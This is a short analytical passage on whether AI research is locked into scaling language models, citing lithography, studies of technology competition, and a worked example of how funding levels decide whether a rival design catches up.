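The essay on new paradigms gives reasons to expect lock-in as well as a quick recovery. According to the essay, frontier laboratories won't risk pursuing other approaches while scaling up language models still improves results. If so, the alternatives will have had little money or testing by the time the laboratories need them, which makes a recovery within months less likely.

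Pease concludes from lithography that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. This is a rule of thumb, but a slightly better design often loses because customers, suppliers and engineers have adapted to the old one, and changing costs them money. Sood and colleagues found that as more technologies competed in a market, performance improved in smaller steps and less often. They suggest this may be because competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. Concentrating on one approach may therefore speed it up, but it may also waste more money and research time if the choice is wrong.

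In a hypothetical example, an established design becomes three times more efficient each year, and a rival starts out ten times less efficient. With generous funding, the rival would improve tenfold a year and catch up in just under two years. With little funding, it would improve only threefold a year and always remain ten times less efficient. The rival's initial efficiency is the same in both cases, so investors who look only at current efficiency would underfund it either way, and the established design would look like the best available.

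To detect lock-in, developers would need to measure how much a rival design improves per unit of research and compute, rather than its current performance. They could give several different designs the same moderate budget, tune each separately, and extend the runs far enough to compare their scaling exponents. This test would cost much less than training a frontier model, but it could miss a design whose advantage appears only at a larger scale.

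Lock-in isn't complete in AI, because LeCun and others have raised large sums to build alternatives outside the main laboratories. Their progress will be useful evidence even if they stay behind. Narrowing the gap with much less money would suggest that better designs are within reach, while falling further behind after years of generous funding would weaken their advocates' case.
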